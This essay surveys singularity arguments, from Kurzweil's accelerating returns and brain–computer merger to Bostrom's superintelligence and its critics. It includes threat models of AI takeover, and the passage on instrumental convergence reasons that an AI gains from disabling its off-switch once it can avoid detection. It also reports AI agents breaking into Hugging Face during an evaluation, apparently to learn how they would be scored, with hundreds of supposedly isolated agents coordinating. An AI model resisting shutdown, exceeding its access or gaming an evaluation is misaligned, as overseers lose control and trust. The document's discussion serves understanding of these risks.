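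Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade. By that measure, the twentieth century achieved about as much as 20 years at the pace of 2000, and the twenty-first would achieve about 20,000 years' worth. (A smooth doubling every decade gives nearer 15,000.)

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), models the growth of computing power mathematically. If computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, both grow exponentially. But the money and effort going into computing also grow exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. If the exponent doubles every decade, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty,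 and 100 million after thirty. Kurzweil thought he saw this pattern in the historical record, where computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

He knew that slightly stronger feedback would produce a true singularity, but he rejected this because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the historical data seemed to him to fit a double exponential. He explained this growth by analogy with networks. When the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so he took the total value of a network with n users to be proportional to n × log(n). If knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to W × log(W), it rises doubly exponentially and never reaches infinity.

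The mathematical difference between the two cases is very small. Ord shows that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the infinity back, and historical data are far too rough to tell a power of 1 from a power of 1.1. Kurzweil's point about finite matter and energy is the better argument, but it rules out endless doubly exponential growth just as firmly. It gives a reason to expect a ceiling, but we can infer little from it about the shape of the curve below. Kurzweil accepted a ceiling of sorts, since he expected the law to hold only until intelligence had nearly saturated the matter and energy within reach.

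Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explained that by "singularity" he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult but not impossible to see. He did not mean a mathematical singularity, like the point of infinite density at the centre. He borrowed Vinge's image, but he is closer to Hanson on how much people can foresee.

The formula in the appendix gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023, Kurzweil's estimate of what it takes to reproduce the functions of a human brain. According to the newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data put the true figure about a hundred times lower. His formula had predicted that lower level for late 2016, so computing was between six and seven years behind the forecast. That is a respectable result for a forecast made 18 years ahead, but it counts against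 the double exponential. If the formula was right in 2005, doublings since then took about 20 months on average, rather than shortening to less than a year.

### Which events count

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

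In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil responds to the objection that he picked events to suit his argument. He cites 15 lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, that show the same acceleration. The lists rebut that objection, but their compilers all lived at about the same time and may share a bias towards the recent past.

Such a bias would produce a straight line of this kind. Suppose people remember events so that the gap after each one is half its distance from the present. An event from a billion years ago is then followed by another 500 million years later, and an event from ten years ago by another five years later. The gaps shrink toward zero as the events approach the present. A Roman scholar who remembered events this way would have found a singularity in Roman times. Veneer Magazine overstates the objection when it claims that any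 graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity "now", since equally spaced events would form a flat line on Kurzweil's chart. The lists could therefore have shown no acceleration, but any acceleration they do show may reflect either history itself or how people remember it.

Theodore Modis, a physicist, supplied some of Kurzweil's data and later became one of his critics. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) describes how he combined 13 lists into 28 "canonical" milestones and calculated how much each had added to the complexity of the world, assuming that all were about equally important. Under that assumption, complexity rises faster whenever the next milestone comes sooner, so the acceleration in complexity is largely the same thing as the shortening of the gaps between milestones.

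Modis considered the memory problem in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that the few greatest events of the past 700,000 years should stay important however distant they become, and that people recognised the importance of most milestones immediately. The first point is reasonable for fire or farming, but the second is doubtful, since biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for more than 30 years.

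He also tested whether the acceleration had continued. If the milestones followed an exponential curve, three more should have appeared, in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, saw none. An S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, put the next milestone around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. A defender of Kurzweil might answer that Modis missed a milestone, the neural networks of the 2010s. Like the chart, the test depends on someone's judgment about which events count.

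Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve. He calculates that only about a tenfold increase remains at Kurzweil's "knee", the point where growth becomes explosive. The arithmetic is sound if the knee is where the S-curve starts to fall behind an exponential. A standard S-curve at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the matching exponential and has a factor of ten to go. But Kurzweil didn't mean that by the knee, and a pure exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Kurzweil also accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one slows, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

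*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* offers a third reading of the milestones. It fits the Kurzweil and Modis series with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The same handful of events has thus supported an exponential, an S-curve and the mathematical singularity that Kurzweil rejects. The events are too few, and too dependent on judgement, to show which curve history follows.

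Individual technologies are easier to measure, but the choice of examples matters here too. A LessWrong review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* accuses him of cherry-picking, and a commenter replies that the charge is of little use without examples, but these are easy to find. Airliners fly no faster than in the 1960s, and the cost of developing a drug has risen steeply, as Thorstad's figures show. Kurzweil claimed his fastest growth rates for information technology, where the evidence is good, but extending them to everything else is a separate forecast.

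### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus used economic statistics to ask whether improvements in computing were about to accelerate growth across the whole economy. Such statistics do not require anyone to choose milestones.

Whether progress in computing speeds up growth across the economy depends on how readily information can replace other goods and inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and the price of computing halves relative to everything else, spending on computing doubles relative to other spending, and the fastest-improving sector gradually becomes most of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same price drop cuts relative spending on computing by about 29%. Sectors that improve slowly, such as housing and personal care, then make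 up a growing share of the economy and hold growth back, however cheap computing becomes.

Nordhaus looked for trends that should appear before a singularity, such as faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to the owners of capital, and information technology making up a larger share of that capital. Most of his tests counted against an approaching singularity. A few trends, including capital's share of income, were moving in the required direction, but so slowly that they would not reach the threshold for many decades. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

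His data end before the present generation of AI, and his tests extend past trends. AI that could do most jobs would change the elasticity he estimated. An explosion inside a few AI companies might also be well advanced before it showed up in national accounts. His results are so much stronger evidence against Kurzweil, who claims that the acceleration has been under way for centuries, than against Good, who expected a new process to begin with a new machine.

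### Merger in three steps

Acceleration alone does not imply that people will share in it. Kurzweil makes a separate argument that they will, which begins with medicine. *The Six Epochs* treats existing neural implants as the beginning of machine intelligence in the brain. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, and electrodes deep in the brain reduce tremor in people with Parkinson's disease.

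Next, billions of nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, would enter the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They could create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to a person's intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil focuses mainly on a link between computers and the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. The computers would act as extra layers of neocortex. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language and science possible.

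In the last step, most of a person's thinking would become non-biological. Kurzweil regards biological intelligence as fixed and expects the machine part to double in power at least every year. If the two start out equal, biology supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years and a millionth after 20. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" in this way. Kurzweil does not see this as the end of humanity, because he thinks our species is defined by its drive to exceed its limits. In his view, the resulting machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

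The evidence for the three steps is very uneven. Medical implants exist and work, but nobody has built a nanobot that can do what the second step requires. The third step depends entirely on the second, and it also equates computing power with intelligence.

Merging with machines might not be the safer path either. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be less dangerous than building AI, but he ended up unsure. Amplification might create what he called "a rather sinister elite" of people who still had the competitiveness humans evolved over millions of years, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

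### Uploading

Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, would move a mind into a machine, which avoids the problem of connecting a brain to one. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, work out how each one behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. If this worked, the copy could think faster than the original when run on faster hardware, and its owner could duplicate it.

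In 2024, biologists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how signals pass from cell to cell, so it is not yet a working model.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* estimates that reproducing the functions of all the brain's regions would take about 10^16 calculations per second. Modeling every connection would take 10^19, which Kurzweil calculates by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal. Hardware would have to double about ten more times to close this thousandfold gap. Neither estimate covers scanning the brain, which is now the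 harder part.

Hanson had doubts about Vinge's claims but thought uploads were likely within a century. They would not be superintelligent at first, but researchers could experiment on a copy in ways they could not on a living person, and keep the changes that worked.

### What brain implants can do

Today's brain–computer interfaces mostly read the movements a person is trying to make. In a speech implant, electrodes record from the cells that control the lips, tongue and voice. A neural network turns the signals into likely speech sounds, and a language model works out the most probable words. Three American teams published landmark results, each with one paralysed participant:

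| Team | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 words |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | About 1,000 words |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | About 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 words |

The participant in Davis, who has motor neurone disease, later used his implant at home to talk at about 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. This is an enormous gain for someone who can no longer speak, but it only partly restores an ability most people have, and no implant has yet made a healthy person think better.

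Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is the best-known firm with larger ambitions. Its device has about 1,000 electrodes on thin threads and lets paralysed people control a computer. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Musk's long-term aim is a "symbiosis" with AI, so that people can keep up with it. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and designed molecules instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. Its work is at the research stage. In a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that merging with machines was probably the best case for humanity.

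### The slow human partner

The case for merging minds with machines rests on the assumption that people are limited mainly by their connection to machines. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits a second with his implant in a 2024 test of cursor control. The company's own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse, so the implant was almost as fast as a healthy hand, though both rates are slow.

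In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found that people process information at about 10 bits a second across many activities. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so nearly all of it is lost before it affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister expect that someone with a brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

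Vinge had been more hopeful in the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought a link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke, and that connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits a second. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, the lower figure is ten times the rate at which a person can output information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised related doubts in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain implants carry surgical risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard. The eyes already send about 10 million bits a second to a part of the brain that specialises in interpreting them, so the limit is how quickly the brain can make sense of information, not how fast it arrives. People also could not simply download knowledge, because each brain represents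 ideas in its own pattern of connections, without a common format like that of computer files.

When a person merges with a machine, the slower human part is a bottleneck, as training runs are in AI research. Suppose the person's contribution takes up 5% of the time that a task now requires, and the machine does the rest. If the machine part becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 14.5% of its original time, which makes it about seven times as fast overall. If the machine part becomes 100 times as fast, the whole task becomes about 17 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the task more than 20 times as fast, because the person's 5% remains. A team of machines with no human step does not have this limit, so merged people would lose a race against machines working alone.

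Those who favour merger can answer that Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, whereas Kurzweil's link would connect the machine directly to the neocortex. The two halves of the brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres without putting thoughts into words, and an artificial layer might exchange signals just as freely. But the two halves learn each other's signals as they develop together. Vinge warned that simply putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain would not work, and suggested connecting it while the brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos. If merger requires this, it may come too late for anyone now alive.

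People could also do less of each task. The head of a large company directs thousands of employees with a few thousand words a day. If the person only sets goals and their share of the time falls from 5% to 0.1%, the limit on the speedup rises from 20-fold to 1,000-fold. But someone instructing a fast AI assistant gets the same benefit without an operation, which removes the main reason for merging.

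Yudkowsky suggested that people with brain–computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. This would be an intelligence explosion that includes people, but a slow one, because each new implant needs surgery and clinical trials, which take years. Developers can release new AI models every few months, so merger could keep pace only if AI progress slowed or the interfaces no longer required surgery.

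### Whether the person survives

Even if the technical problems are solved, it is unclear whether the being that comes out of a merger or an upload is the person who went in. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If a machine scans someone's brain without harming it and starts a copy, the original person is still there, and the copy seems to be somebody else. Destroying the original during the scan would not seem to turn the copy into that person. On this view, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves a close copy.

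In the other case, surgeons replace 1% of the brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way. The person notices no change. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills them, yet after 100 months no biological brain is left. Chalmers concludes that gradual replacement is the safest form of uploading. A sceptic can reply that small changes may add up to a large one even if no single step looks decisive, as when a heap of sand loses one grain at a time. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, would say that identity matters less than whether the later being continues the earlier one's memories, character and plans.

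Kurzweil's merger is gradual, which counts in its favour. But Chalmers's surgeons only replace each part with an equivalent, whereas Kurzweil's machine part keeps growing until the original mind is a millionth of the whole. Even if the brain changed continuously, the person's character or concerns might not survive. Vinge thought anyone who hoped to live for ever could not avoid this problem. A mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow. Once it had grown enough, he asked, what fellow-feeling could it have with the person it used to be?

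## Superintelligence: a level of ability, however reached

Superintelligence is a level of intellectual ability far above the human. An intelligence explosion and a merger of minds with machines are two ways it might be reached. Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his 2014 book, where he also argued that reaching this level would be dangerous by default. The definition does not depend on that argument, and many people accept the definition but reject the argument.

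### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, or how or when it comes about. His book considers five routes: AI, simulated brains, biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. In a passage reprinted by organism.earth, he wrote that having many paths should make us more confident of reaching superintelligence eventually. This holds only if the routes can fail for different reasons. Five independent routes with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the same obstacle would block them all, the chance would stay at 30%.

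Some writers include the cause of superintelligence in its definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture. I. J. Good, who coined the term, defined it by ability alone and then inferred the capacity for self-improvement. His definition is clearer because it lets people ask whether that inference is correct.

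Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A simulated brain running a million times as fast as the original would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it. Even at 10,000 times human speed, a cup falling from a table would seem to take about an hour to reach the floor. A fast mind might cope with this slowness by being very small or by living in a virtual world, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book.

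A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation. It does best on work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom imagined a planet with present-day technology but a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Einstein's calibre, about 700,000 of them would be alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It might, for example, grasp a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as easily as a person recognises a face. Speed alone would not provide this ability. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation by hand, but would understand the result no better than a clerk who copies out a letter in a language he can't read.

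### Intelligence and goals

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use AI to design drugs, demonstrated this on a small scale in 2022. Their system normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed the scoring to reward toxicity, leaving the system's chemical capabilities unchanged, it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

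Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, since a being could excel at all of these and still not care about morality.

The thesis is only about what is possible, though. Real AI systems get their goals from training, and training on human writing may make some goals much more likely than others. So the thesis removes the hope that kindness comes automatically with intelligence, but gives no reason to think that any particular system will have bad goals.

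### Goals that serve other goals

Bostrom's next premise is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, and acquiring resources and better technology. He called this instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 72%, and disabling the switch would raise it to 90%, whether the task is curing a disease or counting bricks.

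By the same arithmetic, trying to disable the switch lowers the system's chance of success if the attempt has more than a 20% chance of being noticed and ending in shutdown. A weak system whose only goal is its task therefore does better to cooperate, and it gains an incentive to resist only as it becomes good enough to get away with it. This means that good behaviour by weak systems is limited evidence of how strong ones will behave.

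Bostrom used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate the danger. According to Understanding AI, he imagined an AI that responds to a request for a proof by turning the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without doing this, but that hardly tests the scenario, because Claude worked with a mathematician on a task he had chosen, and nobody claims that it could have taken over even a data centre.

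A better test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently sought access to its computers because it would help them achieve another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that a person had launched the exercise and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. His objection is a good reason to doubt that such agents are uncontrollable, but it does not explain why they behaved as they did without the safeguards.

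### A decisive lead

An AI's pursuit of resources and self-preservation threatens humanity only if the AI can defeat everyone who opposes it. Bostrom calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The holder could then form what he calls a singleton, a single power that makes the highest-level decisions worldwide. A singleton might be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government, so the term does not imply a bad outcome.

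The value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit just under four months before the United States launched its own. If AI ability doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 26% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for what he calls a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days. Under a slow takeoff, rivals have time to copy, steal or catch up.

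A party with a large lead may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom answers that political leaders hold back because they doubt they would succeed or because they fear what they might lose, whereas an AI whose goal always benefits from more resources might have fewer such reasons. That depends on the AI's goal, and under the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

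### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to fail

Bostrom's premises allow that developers might give a superintelligence goals that people can live with. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot do this with present methods. Engineers now "grow" a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They can't read the network's goals from those numbers.

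Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training an AI to produce a result does not make it want that result. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and gave people a taste for sweetness. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without providing calories. Similarly, an AI that behaved well throughout training might want something that only coincided with good behaviour there. The difference would show once the AI had options that training never offered, and developers may not get a second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

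El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that neural networks are opaque because they are complex, and that this opacity doesn't prove they have conscious intentions or strategies of their own. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only the weaker claim that developers cannot confirm what goals a network has. A better objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in thousands of situations, examine parts of its workings and retrain it. If AI ability rises gradually, they can also learn from failures that are not yet fatal.

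Much therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. In a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. But nobody can definitely test the goals of a system that is clever enough to recognise a test. If he is right, the methods would improve AI's abilities much faster than anyone's knowledge of its goals. This is a strong reason to doubt that alignment will succeed by default, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the book's title, because it doesn't show that the goals would be fatal.

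### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the discussion should start from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than from intelligence. People today can do far more than people could several thousand years ago, mostly because of better technology and institutions and hardly at all because of better brains. On this view, societies can let AI become very capable and still decide how much access, money and authority it gets.

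Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a formula that makes a similar distinction:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions a system can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term is what a system achieves by discovering new things, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it achieves through sheer authority. Luuk mentions rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm. Because C appears in every term, doubling control doubles competence. Doubling intelligence from 0.5 to 1 raises competence by at most 20%.

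The formula makes the distinction clear but isn't evidence for it, since Luuk chose the three terms and weighted them equally. It also describes a system at one moment, while the danger lies in what happens over time, because a system can use its intelligence to gain control, for instance by finding a security flaw or persuading an employee. Luuk replies that a fast takeover would require a flaw that reaches critical systems, the access to exploit it and enough speed to act before anyone responds, and that whether all three exist depends on the particular system. This is a fair reply, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that some existing systems fall short.

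Companies may also give AI systems power without being tricked into it. An AI assistant that can read its owner's email, spend money and change software is worth more than one that can only give advice, and Luuk acknowledges commercial pressure to widen access and remove approval steps. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms usually adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Their distinction between intelligence and power still holds despite these objections, but it supports less optimism than they draw from it, because the gap protects people only as long as they keep choosing to maintain it.

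### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned a different assumption, that superintelligence must be a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described an economy of specialised AI services. One might design a bridge, another check the design against safety rules and a third estimate the cost, while people decide what to build. Other services would develop new ones, so AI could improve AI without any system improving itself. Together, the services could meet Bostrom's standard for ability.

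This weakens the premise about instrumental goals. A service with a fixed task, budget and end point has little to gain from avoiding shutdown after it delivers its answer, and no use for a planet's resources.

The usual reply is that customers want agents, because a system that completes a whole project is more convenient than a dozen that each return part of it for a person to assemble. The market has moved toward agents since 2019. Companies now sell general models that write code, browse the web and operate other software, and the same family of models proves theorems and answers email.

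Separate systems also may not stay separate. METR found that the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Drexler's services would have narrower tasks and fewer tools than those agents, so the incident does not refute his design. He showed that superintelligent ability is possible without a superintelligent agent, and that developers would have to choose it despite commercial pressure.

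### Experiments take time

Luuk mainly argues against a fast takeoff. A superintelligence begins with roughly the knowledge of its time, and to build something radically new in the physical world, it must test which of its ideas work. Luuk suggests that Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without the two thousand years of mathematics and measurement that came between them. Even an AI that is very good at thinking of hypotheses must wait a month for the results of a month-long experiment.

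Luuk tested this with a simulation in which an agent chooses hypotheses, tries them and builds on those that work. Intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would be productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 91% and 19%, so the superintelligent agent advances about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises toward a limit of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

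The simulations stayed below this ceiling. When most of the relevant knowledge was already available and no hypothesis was a guaranteed dead end, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. When three-quarters of the hypotheses were dead ends, its advantage rose to 7.5 times, mainly because the ordinary agent had slowed down. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, because each physical test took 100 times as long. Adding steps that required slow authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8, because it wasted little time elsewhere and so spent a larger share of its total time waiting for approval.

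The ceiling of nine depends on the ordinary agent finding the best hypothesis 10% of the time, no matter how many wrong ones there are. In a harder field, its chance might be one in a million, and the possible advantage would be correspondingly larger.

The agents in the simulation also test hypotheses one at a time, whereas good scientists design experiments that rule out many at once. Finding the true hypothesis among 1,000 takes about 500 tests on average if each test covers one hypothesis, but only ten if each test eliminates half of those that remain. Greater intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, even though it cannot shorten an experiment that takes a month.

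Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that even discoveries made by reasoning have had to wait for confirmation, such as the Higgs boson, a particle physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Physicists needed that confirmation before they could call the particle real, but an AI may need only a well-supported guess to act.

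Luuk accepts that the argument mostly does not apply to purely digital domains, because a program can test other programs in seconds. A fast takeoff through computer networks therefore remains possible, while one that depends on inventing new physical technology looks much less likely. Alexandr Wang forecasts, in remarks printed in TheWrap, that nearly every field could move faster than people can understand or monitor. That forecast is in tension with his admission that experimentation remains a gap. Even so, Luuk expects major physical breakthroughs to take only months to years, which is less time than many governments need to pass a law.

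### How to tell whether superintelligence has arrived

Superintelligence has no agreed threshold, as NDTV observes, and Marcus complained in July 2026 that none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined the term. Bostrom's definition suggests checking for breadth ("virtually all domains") and a large margin over people ("greatly exceeds"). A claim about performance also has to cover reliability and work outside tests, because a system that succeeds only occasionally, or only on prepared questions, does not outperform a good professional.

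The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do worst on breadth. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told an NDTV conference in October that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with tasks that people find fairly easy. Yann LeCun's examples of driving and robotics also suggest this weakness, although a reader told him that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. A fair test would use tasks chosen by someone other than the developer, including management, teaching and negotiation as well as mathematics and code.

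Chess programs outperform humans by a large margin. The best are rated roughly 800 points above the world champion, who would have an expected score of about 1% against them. Nobody can yet measure such a gap in mathematical research. Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described Levent Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has drafted a rival proof of about 940 pages without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if it proves correct, an unaided person could have reached the result.

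The proof is weak evidence of reliability. According to the Lean community blog, two of the programs that checked it come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. With checkers like these, an AI can make any number of mistakes and still deliver a perfect answer. Most work has no such check, and an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. Explaining the proof in ordinary language is one task without such a check. The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

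The evidence from outside prepared tests is mixed. The Riemann hypothesis was an unsolved problem with no answer to memorise, so the proof is excellent evidence of mathematical ability. Marcus pointed to employers who had cut jobs because of AI and were hiring again, some of them citing its cost and limitations. Hiring is a slow and noisy measure, since firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. But if a system greatly exceeded people at nearly everything, its limitations should not leave many employers needing more staff.

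By Bostrom's definition, Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence has "unequivocally" arrived is wrong, mainly because current AI isn't broad or reliable enough. That may soon change, since the proof came little more than three months after the failed attempt described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The absence of superintelligence is also only limited reassurance, because an AI that excelled only at hacking or AI research could be dangerous long before it could teach a class or run a hospital.

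### What companies mean by the word

Companies have begun to add adjectives to "superintelligence" that change what would count as building it. Meta's "personal superintelligence", which Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2025, is an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's own goals. "Personal" describes who would direct the AI rather than its level of ability, so an assistant in smart glasses could fit the description without outperforming experts at anything.

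Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" departs further from Bostrom's definition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, introduced the term in November 2025 for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. This is closer to Drexler's services than to an intellect that excels in virtually all domains. It also makes obedience part of the definition, although Bostrom and his critics disagree about whether a superintelligence would obey. Microsoft could use the term for a system that diagnoses disease better than any doctor, but under Bostrom's definition that system would still be narrow AI.

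## Succession: AI taking humanity's place

Superintelligence would not by itself end human rule, because a system far more intelligent than people might still work for them. Discussions of succession often don't distinguish between a forecast that AI will displace humanity, an explanation of how that could happen without any hostile act, and a judgement that it would be good. A person can accept any of these and reject the others.

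Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to end up ruling people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He saw no way to avoid this and did not think it required hostility, but he called it "not my preferred outcome". His greatest fear was that everyone might die. This is a single anonymous remark, although Teslo says such thinking is not unusual in San Francisco.

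### From Butler to Moravec

The forecast is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He compared small modern watches with the bulky clocks they descended from, and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. He predicted that machines would eventually be to people what people are to horses and dogs, because people kept giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would still depend on human care, but he called for an immediate war to the death against every machine. He was partly joking, but he saw that people could have reason to object to losing their place even if they lived comfortably afterwards.

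In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author argues that machines could evolve even though they cannot reproduce on their own. Red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system, and people could do for machines what bees do for clover. If so, people would also have a good deal of influence over what kind of machine spreads, because clover that bees ignore leaves no seed.

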